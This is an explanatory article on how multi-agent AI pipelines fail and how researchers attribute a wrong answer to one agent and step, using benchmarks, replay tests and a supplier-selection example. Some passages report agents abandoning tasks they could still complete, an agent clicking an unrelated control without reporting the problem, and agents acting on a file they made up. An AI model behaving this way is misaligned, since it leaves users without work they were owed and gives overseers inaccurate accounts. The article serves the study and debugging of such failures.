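Some of the runs included automatic retries, which never repaired polluted context, conflicting outputs or premature action and only delayed discovery of the error. Chen and colleagues conclude that a pipeline has to detect and locate such faults, because repeating the step won't remove them.

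This result was partly due to the experiment's design, because the planted fault stayed in the prompt during each retry and the model faced the same false information every time. In terms of the earlier model, p was close to zero and further rounds couldn't change it. Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored zero on all three faults. Claude Opus 4.8 got only three of the conflicting-output runs right, or 10%.

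The perfect score for tool errors is not evidence for retries either, because Claude recovered in every arithmetic run, including those with no retry, by doing the calculation itself when the tool failed. A worker that can't reach a certificate register can't work out the missing information itself, so it may need to retry, which may well work if the register was only briefly unavailable.

Chen and colleagues also gave a model the correct value from the previous stage and permission to fix anything that looked wrong. It recovered from 67% of the faults that weren't tool errors. Without the correct value, it recovered from 8%, about the same as the ordinary pipeline. The model could use the correct value to repair faults, but it seldom worked out on its own that the value it had received was wrong.

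All of this involved a single agent and simple sums, with prompts standing in for the other agents. The failure rates therefore say little about real pipelines. But the mechanism is plausible wherever a retry keeps the old context. If the coordinator's brief says that all the suppliers have valid certificates, a worker that repeats the comparison will probably accept this each time. The coordinator should correct the brief before it asks for another attempt, and should start the worker with a fresh context. (Rerunning a step with one input changed is also a way to test whether that input caused the failure.)

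### Loops that don't stop, and loops that stop too soon

Some loops have no effective limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for such loops and confirmed 68 cases in 47 projects. The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was an unlimited retry after an error or rejection. When the model in an assistant published by NVIDIA returned an empty answer, the program added "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and called the model again. Nothing limited the number of calls, and each one made the context longer.

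These projects are less than 1% of the total, but the search covered only missing limits visible in the code. It missed at least seven cases that other methods found. It also didn't count loops that waste every round until they reach a limit, which are probably more common.

To stop a loop, a limit has to cover the step that repeats. If a worker may make at most 20 tool calls but the coordinator can restart it any number of times, the total number of calls is still unlimited. Loops can also form between agents that share a file or database. Anthropic describes one agent writing a finding, a second responding to it, and the first replying again, with neither getting closer to an answer.

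*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends several independent conditions for ending a loop. The loop succeeds only if a checker confirms that the goal has been met. It should also stop if it reaches a step limit (typically 20 to 50), uses up its budget for tokens, time or money, hits an error that no retry can fix, or makes no progress over several rounds. A program can detect a lack of progress by comparing recent outputs or error messages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), for example, flags an agent that makes the same tool call with the same arguments three times in a row, which happened in 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of another's.

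The results on repeated drafts support this kind of check, but it can miss a loop whose output keeps changing. In the supplier case, for example, the growing price table would make every draft different. A better measure is whether the number of unresolved defects is falling. That requires the checker to keep a list of defects instead of writing a new general comment each time.

When progress stops, the *Guide* recommends escalating instead of trying again. Anthropic suggests passing the task to a person or returning the best attempt with a description of its problems. Another option is to use a stronger model, which experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest would make better use of the existing comments.

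Loops can also end too early, usually because the checker accepts a bad answer. Anthropic gives the example of a checker told only to see whether the output is good. This matches the first row of the table above, where the loop ends after one round without improving anything. A low limit on rounds can also stop useful work. Some models were still improving near the eighth revision in the exact-length tasks, but in tasks about word choice and position, most of the gains came early.

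The right limit on the number of passes depends partly on how the loop decides it has finished. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) separates critique, which ends when a model judges the work good enough, from repair, which continues until a test passes. It reports that critique in deployed systems usually settles within one or two passes. More passes risk needless edits or switching back and forth between versions. There is more reason to continue when the loop can run a test, such as a program's test suite, because each failure shows something that is still wrong.

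Tests are usually the best available checker for anything a program can examine, though they can be wrong too, as Stroebl and colleagues showed. For example, a short program could compare the expiry date of the recommended supplier's certificate with today's date. If the certificate had lapsed, the program would reject the answer and name the supplier and the date in its comment. But a test, like a required field, covers only what somebody thought to include.

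### Should a program control the loop?

In many agent systems, the model decides whether to continue, which step comes next and when the task is finished. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that ordinary code should make these decisions whenever the task's structure is known in advance. Their example is summarising eight web pages. A model that controls the loop may fetch one page twice, skip another or stop early, while three lines of code will visit each page exactly once.

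Small risks accumulate when a model makes a series of control decisions. If it makes each one correctly 99% of the time, it gets 50 in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰, assuming independent errors). A better model lowers the risk at each step but can't remove it, whereas a loop in code always runs the specified number of times. The model may also fail to follow instructions such as "run the tests before you finish".

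In Qi and colleagues' design, the program runs the loop and calls the model only for work that needs judgement, such as writing a summary or assessing a draft. The program doesn't have to fix every step in advance. In an open-ended search for security flaws, the model chooses each step, while the program limits the number of steps and decides when to stop. In a code review with one agent per file, the program can retry an agent that stalls, pass the file to a stronger model, or record that the file was not reviewed.

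Qi and colleagues tested an agent of this kind on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer desktop. Running Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 86.8% of the tasks within a limit of 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with a limit of 100 steps. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only three of the benchmark's domains, and the two systems may differ in more than what controls the loop. They didn't test their own agent with the model in control, so it is unknown how much that difference affected the score.

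Code also doesn't improve the checker. A program can guarantee that a check happens before the answer goes out, but a checker that accepts 30% of wrong answers will still do so when the loop is written in code. Code doesn't guarantee that a loop will end, either. The endless loops that Hou and colleagues found were in ordinary programs whose developers had left out a limit. One of Qi and colleagues' own sketches, which keeps replacing a faulty function until a new version passes its tests, also has no limit on attempts.

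They concede that a model may be better at directing exploratory work with no known structure. Much of a coordinator's job is exploratory, since the first reports may show that the original plan was wrong. A research pipeline could sensibly let the coordinator decide what to investigate, while a program counts the rounds, enforces the budget and runs the required checks. In the supplier case, the program would check the certificate before releasing any recommendation. If the coordinator recommended the same supplier after two rejections, the program would send the answer to a person, with the failed check and worker C's report.

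## What does it mean to say that one agent caused the wrong answer?

Suppose the mistakes in the supplier case form a longer chain. The company asks for the cheapest supplier that can deliver within a month and says nothing about safety. The run then goes wrong in four steps:

1. The coordinator's brief tells worker C to collect each supplier's official documents, without mentioning safety.
2. Worker C finds that the cheapest supplier's safety certificate has lapsed and reports this in a footnote.
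3. The coordinator recommends the cheapest supplier and leaves out the certificate.
4. The checker, whose job is to compare the answer with the reports, accepts it.

Assume that correcting any one of these steps would have changed the recommendation. If the brief had asked about safety, for example, worker C would have put the lapse in its first line and the coordinator would have acted on it. Researchers have proposed several rules for identifying the step responsible for a failed run. In this example, the rules lead to four different steps and three different agents.

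| Rule for choosing the responsible step | Step | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake, given what the agent had in its context | 2 | Worker C |
| Earliest correction that rescues the run | 1 | Coordinator |
| Point where failure becomes inevitable, given each agent's duties | 4 | Checker |
| Correction that most reduces the failure, if none is enough alone | 3 | Coordinator |

### Four rules, four culprits

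The first rule comes from Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026). In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, they had people mark the first mistake in runs by coding, computer-use and science agents, judging each step only on the evidence available at the time. By that standard, the coordinator's brief was defensible because the company hadn't asked about safety. Worker C made the first mistake when it put the lapsed certificate, which it had in its context, in a footnote. If the request had mentioned safety, the first mistake would have been the coordinator's.

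However, a first mistake does not always cause a failure. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore ask which correction would have turned the failure into a success. If several corrections would work, they choose the earliest. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with the responsible agent and step. In the supplier case, the earliest correction is a better brief, if the brief counts as a mistake.

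*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers who was supposed to catch the error. In its benchmark of 220 failed runs, TraceElephant, the responsible step is the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later verifier whose job is to detect such errors misses it, the verifier is responsible, because the run could still have recovered until then. In the supplier case, the checker had that job, so the fault is the checker's. If its only task had been to verify prices, no agent after the coordinator would have been responsible for noticing the omission, and the fault would move back to step 3.

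The fourth rule covers failures that no single correction would fix. Suppose worker A has also misread a price, so the best supplier looks too expensive. Correcting the price alone changes nothing, because the supplier with the lapsed certificate is still the cheapest. Catching the lapsed certificate alone leads to a certified supplier that costs more than the best one. For such cases, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. A better brief might not help, because worker C or the coordinator could still mishandle the certificate. A rejection from the checker might not help either, because the coordinator could ignore it. Correcting the coordinator's answer would certainly rule out the supplier with the lapsed certificate, so the fault is again the coordinator's, but for its answer rather than its brief.

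### Did not recover, or could not?

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "unrecoverable". Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, look for the earliest failure from which the agents did not recover. Nobody recovered from worker C's footnote, so this rule would point to worker C or the brief. Chen and colleagues' formal definition is the first step after which every feasible continuation fails. That is step 4, because until then the checker could still have rejected the answer. *Failure as a Process* (2026) explicitly uses the weaker sense, in which an error is unrecoverable if the researchers saw no recovery from it, even if recovery was possible.

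The choice of definition changes the labels of real runs. Barke and colleagues describe a Who&When run in which the coordinator recovered from the labelled failure by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. The run became unrecoverable only later, after an error about a file that the agents had made up.

*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) proves that a web agent's failed run always has exactly one fatal step. The proof assumes that the agent has a limited number of steps, that it could have solved the task at the start, and that a website always responds to the same action in the same way. Once no remaining sequence of actions can succeed, none can succeed later either, so the task changes from solvable to unsolvable exactly once, at the fatal step.

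This doesn't settle the supplier case. The run crosses that line when the checker accepts the answer, but the first three mistakes were just as necessary for the failure. The last assumption also fails in a pipeline, because the other agents may respond differently to the same message.

Looking for the point of no return also tends to put the blame near the end of a run. A language model can write almost anything, so an agent could usually still correct the error until the answer goes out. Considering only agents with a duty to check helps only partly. If a final checker is supposed to catch every error, it is responsible for every wrong answer, and the labels no longer distinguish between earlier mistakes.

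### The counterfactual test

Zhang and colleagues' definition is the most widely used, and Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, still adopt it. Let τ be the recorded run, with Z(τ) = 1 if it failed and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t, and let τ′ be the same run with a correct action at that step. The mistake is a decisive error if

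Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If C(τ) is the set of all decisive errors in the run, the responsible agent and step are

(i\*, t\*) = the pair (i, t) in C(τ) with the smallest t

Which error counts as decisive depends on what happens after step t in the corrected run. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions "are adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that later agents make no mistakes. Correcting the first mistake would then always make the run succeed, so the earliest decisive error would be the first mistake. Liao and colleagues instead let the run continue from the correction, so later agents may still fail. The two definitions differ only on this second reading.

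The test also has trouble singling out a cause when there are several mistakes. All four mistakes in the supplier case are decisive, because correcting any one of them would have prevented the failure. The test doesn't make the brief more of a cause than the footnote, so choosing the earliest mistake is just a convention for breaking the tie.

When each of several mistakes is enough to spoil the answer by itself, the test can fail to identify any agent as the cause. In the version with the misread price, no single correction leads to the best supplier, so C(τ) is empty if the other agents behave as before. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) uses the standard illustration, in which two arsonists each drop a match in a forest where one match would be enough. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had dropped a match, yet it seems wrong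 to say that neither caused the fire. Wang, Wang and colleagues' rule avoids this problem only if failure comes in degrees. If the answer is simply right or wrong, correcting one of the two faults does not reduce the failure.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) uses a measure of responsibility that comes in degrees. In the simplest case, if n actions would all have to change to prevent the outcome, each has a responsibility of 1/n. The arsonists get one half each. In the original supplier case, changing one action is enough, so the coordinator, worker C and the checker each get 1, since the degrees don't have to add up to 1. Workers A and B get 0. The measure is therefore useful for ruling out two agents, but it doesn't distinguish between the other three.

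### Running the step again

Rerunning the pipeline with one step changed may not show whether that step caused the wrong answer, because a language model can write a different text each time, even from the same context. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that regenerating one step also regenerates every step after it, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter.

Suppose the coordinator mentions the certificate in 40% of its drafts but happened to omit it in the recorded run. If a developer resamples worker B's report on delivery times and reruns the rest of the pipeline, 40% of the new answers will mention the certificate, even though the new report has no effect on whether they do.

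Shah blames the latest step at which a redraw still measurably changes the outcome. This is the reverse of taking the earliest correction. If the checker sometimes rejects the answer on a second attempt, the checker is responsible. Shah tested the rule on small artificial models with a known cause, so it is unclear how well it works on real pipelines.

Blame is also harder to assign when mistakes matter only in combination. Suppose the answer goes wrong only if worker C uses a footnote and the coordinator also overlooks it. If the developer holds the coordinator's oversight fixed, worker C's use of the footnote looks fully responsible, and vice versa. If the developer instead resamples the other step each time, and that step usually goes right, both mistakes look nearly harmless. Shah divides the blame between such steps with Shapley values, which average a step's effect over all combinations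 of the others.

When agents behave randomly, we have to ask how much a correction lowers the chance of failure, not just whether it makes the run succeed, and someone must decide how large a reduction is enough to call the mistake a cause. A successful rerun is still good evidence that the mistake contributed. *TrajAudit* (2026) resumes coding runs from a corrected step and treats success as evidence that the step lies on a causal path to the failure, but not as proof that it was the only cause.

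### How messy are real failures?

Real runs often contain several candidates for the cause of a wrong answer. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 Who&When runs and judged the labels of 14 uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible point of failure. In five, agents shared the fault. In one run, for example, the coordinator told the browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated without reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. Ma and colleagues conclude that blaming a single step is "often ill-posed", because different changes can each repair the same run.

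In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a Claude model to trace 95 failed runs back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. They found a second, independent fault in 34 of the runs. In the 88 runs from Who&When, which also have human labels, the earliest fault matched the labelled step in 40 runs, came before it in 37 and came after it in 11. When it came before, this was usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the labelled step acted on. These counts are rough because no human has yet checked a sample of the traces.

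A text search showed that in 25 of the 58 Who&When runs from one hand-built system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinator, and the program running the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of these runs, the agent labelled as responsible was not the coordinator. That agent may well have made a serious mistake before the crash, but the immediate source of the answer was the program. The labels can't record this because they have to name an agent.

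### Do experts agree on who is to blame?

Chen and colleagues measured agreement between their three annotators before any discussion. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they observed with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. Because alpha corrects for chance, 0.64 doesn't mean that the annotators agreed 64% of the time. If two random labels would differ in 90% of cases, for instance, an alpha of 0.64 would mean that the annotators' labels differed in about 32%. Chen and colleagues don't state how many runs had more than one annotator in that first round, so it is hard to know how precise the two values are. The annotators then discussed the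 doubtful cases until they all agreed, and the published labels don't show where they had differed.

Zhang and colleagues' annotators also discussed their labels until they reached a consensus. Each annotator had initially been unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that judging which mistake was most serious can be subjective.

Other studies report somewhat higher agreement using Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for pairs of annotators. Kappa was 0.73 for the location of the first mistake in Rahman and colleagues' runs and 0.78 for the decisive step in *TrajAudit*. Barke and colleagues reached 0.89 on 30 runs with a shared set of guidelines. Clear rules probably help. Simpler runs may also help, since the first two studies did not focus on teams of agents. But high agreement only shows that annotators apply a rule in the same way, and they would agree perfectly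 if they always blamed the last agent.

Models' answers differ too. In *ReCast* (2026), three leading models picked a root cause for each of 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766, about half, and 384 needed manual review.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats this disagreement as information. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently read 289 runs and marked every step that they thought had led to failure, giving a reason and a better action for each. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and would count starting with code as a mistake, while another would accept it as a reasonable choice.

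These percentages aren't comparable with an alpha of 0.64, because the MP-Bench experts could mark as many steps as they liked. A strict expert would mark many steps that a lenient one wouldn't, even if they agreed about the worst mistake. Some of the steps marked by only one expert may also have been marked in error.

In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them and suggest repairing the top ones first. This keeps the minority views, which are lost in a consensus label, but the mistake that most experts notice isn't necessarily the most damaging one. In the supplier case, all three experts would probably mark the coordinator's omission. Perhaps only one would mark the brief, although a better brief would also have prevented the failure.

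### Is one label still useful?

Wang, Wang and colleagues defend the single label on practical grounds, as the most actionable point for repairing a failure. This argument has some merit, because one label at least gives a developer a place to start reading. Barke and colleagues counted 295 failures in 44 runs of one system, almost seven per run, including some that the agents recovered from. A developer can't fix all of them at once, and many will disappear once an earlier one is fixed.

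It is less convincing as a verdict. When several repairs would work, Liao and colleagues use rules to assign responsibility, for example between the agent that wrote a plan and the one that carried it out. These rules make the labels consistent, but a different and equally sensible rule would name a different agent. *SearchAuditor* (2026) offers a good compromise by keeping one root cause per run while also accepting a range of nearby steps and adding a written instruction for the repair. The instruction is probably more useful to a developer than the exact step number.

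Causing a failure is also different from being at fault for it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises psychological theories in which someone can have a causal role without being responsible, and be responsible without being blameworthy. Du and Chen separate an agent's duty, its breach of that duty, and whether the breach changed the outcome. A checker that skips its check has breached its duty even if the answer happens to be right. Worker C's footnote contributed to the wrong recommendation, but nobody had told worker C that safety mattered.

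Identifying the agent that caused a failure is separate from deciding what to fix. The counterfactual test hypothetically replaces an action in one past run with a correct one, while a developer can only change the instructions, tools, models or code for future runs. Sometimes the agent that failed couldn't have done better. Ma and colleagues found runs that no new instruction from the coordinator could make succeed, because the browsing agent had no way to jump to the bottom of a page and couldn't process PDF files. After they fixed both problems, new instructions were enough to make three of those runs succeed.

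The best repair may not involve the agent that made the mistake. In 68 of Wang, Wen and colleagues' 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only seven. The researchers judged that an independent checker reading this unused evidence could have found the problem in 74% of the runs, though they didn't rerun any with one.

The most useful change for the supplier company might be the automatic expiry-date check suggested earlier. It would guard against all four mistakes, and the company could add it without deciding which agent was to blame.

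## How well can the responsible agent be found?

People can usually trace a failed run to an agent and a step, but the work is slow. In Zhang and colleagues' study, three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 failed runs in Who&When, or roughly 27 minutes per run. Researchers have therefore tried using language models instead. On the same runs, the best method as of late 2026 matches the experts' label for the agent 72% of the time and for the exact step 53%.

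### Four ways to read a trace

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tried three methods, mainly with GPT-4o:

- **All at once.** The model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake.
- **Halving.** The model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

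Reading the whole log at once was the most accurate way to find the responsible agent, at 53.5%, compared with 21% for picking at random. It found the responsible step only 9% of the time, which is worse than the 12% from picking at random. Reading the log step by step was the most accurate way to find the step, at 14.2%.

A model that reads the whole trace at once can compare the agents' behaviour throughout, but it often fails to pinpoint the step in a long one. Reading step by step avoids that problem, but the model can't see what happened later, and one false alarm ends the search. If it wrongly stopped at 5% of harmless steps, it would get past the first 29 only 23% of the time (0.95²⁹). If the model instead halves the trace repeatedly, it can't undo a wrong choice. A trace of 64 steps takes six choices, and if each is right 80% of the time, all six are right only 26% of the time. On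 the longest traces, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the labelled steps.

On the runs from a hand-built system, reading step by step also used more tokens, about 88,000 per run compared with 17,000 for reading all at once. Zhang and colleagues then combined the two methods, first choosing an agent from the whole trace and then checking only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3% but used 149,000 tokens.

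Even these weak methods had some use. Reading all at once came within five steps of the labelled mistake 43% of the time on the hand-built system, which would tell a developer where to start. All three methods and the experts blamed the web-browsing agent most often across these runs. That may be enough for a developer choosing which agent to improve first, although a model that simply tends to blame browsing agents would get the same result.

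Chen and colleagues added a fourth method in their tests on TraceElephant, their benchmark of 220 failed runs. It lets the model inspect a trace as a developer would, with tools to list every step's output and open any step's full input and output. When GPT-4o also had the correct answer to the task, it found the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3%. Without the answer, it scored 59.1% and 26.1%.

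The tools themselves added little, since reading the same traces all at once scored 62.2% and 28.1%. Reading the traces step by step found the right step only 16.7% of the time, although it had been the best method for finding the step on Who&When. Chen and colleagues suggest that the longer inputs in their traces overwhelmed the model.

### Why outputs alone are not enough

The contents of the log made more difference than the reading method. Who&When records what each agent wrote but leaves out much of what it received, including its instructions and the exact history in its context. In the supplier case, an output-only log might show worker C's report, with the lapsed certificate in a footnote, followed by an answer that doesn't account for it. That log would look the same whether the coordinator overlooked the footnote or the surrounding program cut off the end of the report before passing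 it on.

Chen and colleagues estimate that developers using such logs could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures. To measure how much the missing information matters, they hid parts of their own traces from the tool-equipped model.

| What GPT-4o could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system and its agents | 57% | 23% |
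| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Full traces therefore raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points, a relative increase of 76%. Some of this gain may come from how Chen and colleagues defined the responsible step, which depends on whether a later agent had a duty to catch the error. An agent's duties are usually described in its prompt, which a model given only outputs can't read. A developer who only wants to find the first mistake might lose less accuracy without full traces.

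Early mistakes are hard to find even with full traces. In runs of Magentic-One, a system with a coordinator and specialised workers, step accuracy was 52% for errors in the last third of a run but 8% for errors in the first third. A bad plan can look reasonable until the workers have acted on it, while a failed search is obvious at once. This is a serious weakness for master-worker pipelines because the coordinator writes the plan and the briefs first.

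### Planted errors and the scores of late 2026

Expert labels are expensive, and experts often disagree about them. Who&When Pro, a benchmark from July 2026, uses deliberately created failures instead. Its developers replay a recorded run up to a chosen step and inject one error there, so they know the faulty step in advance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, report 12,326 labels made this way.

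Three recent methods have performed best on the two Who&When benchmarks. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps used information from which earlier steps. The model then marks suspicious steps, follows their effects through the run, and chooses the step that best explains the failure.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) also maps these dependencies, but then checks how each agent used what it received. For each step, a model examines up to two earlier steps that the step seems to rely on, and judges whether the agent introduced an error, repeated one or repaired one. In one run, a program correctly found that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu. An agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. Because the dependencies connect all these steps, the check is needed to show that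 the error began with the misreading.

*ReCast* uses a different kind of evidence, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes the trace. A small network trained on labelled failures ranks the steps from these numbers.

| Method | Who&When, agent | Who&When, step | Who&When Pro, agent | Who&When Pro, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2025 scores from Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% | – | – |
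| DeFA, from Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| BLADE, from Guo and colleagues | 64.1% | 46.7% | 59.2–84.0% | 56.6–80.9% |
| *ReCast* | – | 41.6% | – | 91.4% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Guo and colleagues withheld the correct answers and report Who&When Pro scores for three systems separately. Deng and colleagues used 300 Pro runs to test how well the faulty step could be found, but only 89 for the responsible agent. ReCast's network was trained on other Pro runs before it was tested, which probably explains much of its lead.

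Every method did much better on planted errors than on natural ones. Deng and colleagues tried the simplest method, having GLM-5.2 read each trace all at once, and it found the right step in 17.9% of Who&When runs, where the errors are natural, and 69.7% of Pro runs, where they are planted. When BLADE's checks flagged an agent for introducing an error, the flagged step was the labelled one 59.5% of the time in the Pro runs from Magentic-One and 11.9% of the time in Who&When. Planted errors may be easier to find because they stand out from the text around them. A natural failure may also contain several mistakes, and another expert might dispute its label.

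Some Pro logs also contain information that reveals the injected step. Magentic-One keeps a record of the coordinator's instructions, and the injected error changes the message but not this record. Guo and colleagues found that the one message that didn't match its record was the injected step in 636 of 811 runs. They removed the record before testing, but a model trained on the raw logs could learn to detect this mismatch instead of the error itself.

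Progress on TraceElephant has been slower. ReCast found the labelled step in 35.7% of runs from one system and 27.0% of runs from Magentic-One. GPT-4o, given tools and the correct answers, had earlier scored about 31% for each system on nearly the same runs.

BLADE's checks may also be poor at catching omissions. They record a finding when an agent misuses a source, but not when it fails to use one. If the coordinator ignored worker C's footnote, the check would probably record nothing for that handoff. The model that makes the final choice reads the whole trace and can attribute the failure to any step, so it could still find the omission.

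An imperfect diagnosis can still be useful. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. The agent's accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis. This gain is better evidence that the diagnoses are useful in practice than their agreement with labels.

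### What would a guess score?

A high score means little if a rule that ignores the trace does just as well. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always blaming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on three parts of their own benchmark, SILENT-Bench, and that none of the methods they tested did better on those parts.

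In SILENT-Bench, agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. Most failures occur when the agent gives up on a task it could still have completed, so no step in them made failure inevitable. The benchmark labels the point where the agent gives up, which is nearly always at the end. Naagarajan and Streif used replay to check 596 failures and found a step that put the goal out of reach in only 66 (11%). On failures with such a step, always naming the last step was little better than chance.

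They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best fixed position:

L = Acc − A

Acc is the method's accuracy, and A is the accuracy of always naming the first, middle or last step, whichever is most accurate. On the hand-built system in Who&When, always naming the last step is right 12% of the time, while the best method in Zhang and colleagues' original test scored 8.8%. BLADE scores 31.0% on the same system, so L is 19 points. On the rest of Who&When, always naming the first step is right 16% of the time and BLADE scores 54.0%, so L is 38 points. The objection therefore undermines some early results on Who&When but not the recent ones.

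A low score can also mean that a model doesn't know the labelling rule. In one part of SILENT-Bench, Mistral-Small-24B found the labelled step 41% of the time. When Naagarajan and Streif told it to name the point where the agent gave up, its accuracy rose to 85%. A developer who asks a model for "the responsible step" should therefore say which definition to use.

### Testing a diagnosis by replay

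Replaying a failed run directly tests whether fixing the step blamed for the failure would have helped, which agreement with a label doesn't show. A program restores the run to its state just before that step, substitutes a different action, and lets the agents continue. If they then succeed, the new action may have helped, or they may have succeeded by chance.

To separate the two, Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add a placebo, in which the program restores the same state and repeats the original action. The score, which they call causal repair, is

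ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Here t is the chosen step, aₜ is the original action and a′ is its replacement. The pipeline continues k times from each action, and Yⱼ is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose a developer moves the lapsed certificate from worker C's footnote to the first line of its report, and four of five continuations then reject the supplier. If two of five reject it in the placebo runs, which keep the original footnote, the repair score is 80% − 40%, or 40 points. Without the placebo runs, the developer would attribute all 80 points to the change.

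Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failed runs from a simulated online retailer. An agent with 15 tools had to handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Each model read a failed run, chose one step and supplied one replacement action. The model could not send the agent advice, because the program discarded explanations and shortened other text. The agent then continued five times with the replacement and five times with its original action.

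Grok 4.7 had the highest repair score, 51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, 32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the results don't support a ranking. Claude Haiku 5.5's score rose to 47.4 when Canale and Soulis let it reason for longer.

In the placebo condition, restarting the agent from a random step with its original action led to success 27.7% of the time. A test without a placebo would have credited a model with those successes even if its diagnosis was useless.

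The test also shows how precise a repair has to be. In one run, the agent issued refunds and then sent the customer an incomplete e-mail. Nine models replaced the e-mail and scored 60 to 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the last refund, one step earlier, and scored −60. None of the five continuations from its change succeeded, while three of five succeeded when the agent repeated its original refund.

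Always choosing the last step did not work here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 when it could choose any step and 28.1 when it had to choose the last. (Canale and Soulis attribute Naagarajan and Streif's range of 67% to 96% to existing benchmarks in general, but it comes only from the three parts of SILENT-Bench.)

### A good repair need not mark the cause

Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. A model can repair the run by making the agent read the policy or by correcting the payment, and either repair gets full credit. But the failure began at step 5, and correcting the payment would not stop the agent from skipping the policy next time. In the supplier case, replacing the coordinator's final answer would always rescue the run but leave the vague brief and the footnote in place.

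The models that agreed most with the others about the cause of a failure were also not always the best at repairing the run. Canale and Soulis scored each model on how often it chose the step that most of the others had chosen. GPT-6 Astra came first on this measure but eighth by repair score.

ReplayRCA tests single agents, so its scores don't show how well a model could tell a coordinator's mistake from a worker's. It is also limited to 62 failures by small models, 41 of them by the same model, and Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent nearly always repeated when restarted. They would have excluded a coordinator that mentions the certificate in 40% of its drafts, although such intermittent failures are probably common in real pipelines. Some failures also need more than one correction, and there were five that no model repaired.

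A model that can explain a failure afterwards may not be able to prevent it. In a second test, a model watched each run without knowing whether it would fail, and could replace one action before an irreversible step, such as a refund. On the 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol's repair score fell from 45.2 when it intervened after the run to 30.6 when it intervened live. In the live test, it tended to step in early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. The three other models that took both tests showed no significant difference between their two scores.

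Developers often don't know which runs have failed, which makes attribution harder still. Naagarajan and Streif used Mistral-24B to check whether agents had completed their tasks, and it labelled 99% of the runs as failures. A monitor that used the agent's internal activations did better. But if 5% of runs fail and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of the good ones, only a quarter of the runs it flags are real failures.

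### Why a replay can mislead

To replay a run accurately, a developer must restore more than the agent's context if the agent has also changed a file, issued a refund or sent an e-mail. If the developer deletes a mistaken refund from the context but does not reverse the payment, the agent continues in a situation that could never have occurred. Web pages may also have changed since the original run. Canale and Soulis avoid these problems with a simulated retailer that always responds to the same actions in the same way. Before each test, their program repeats the recorded actions and checks that every result matches exactly.

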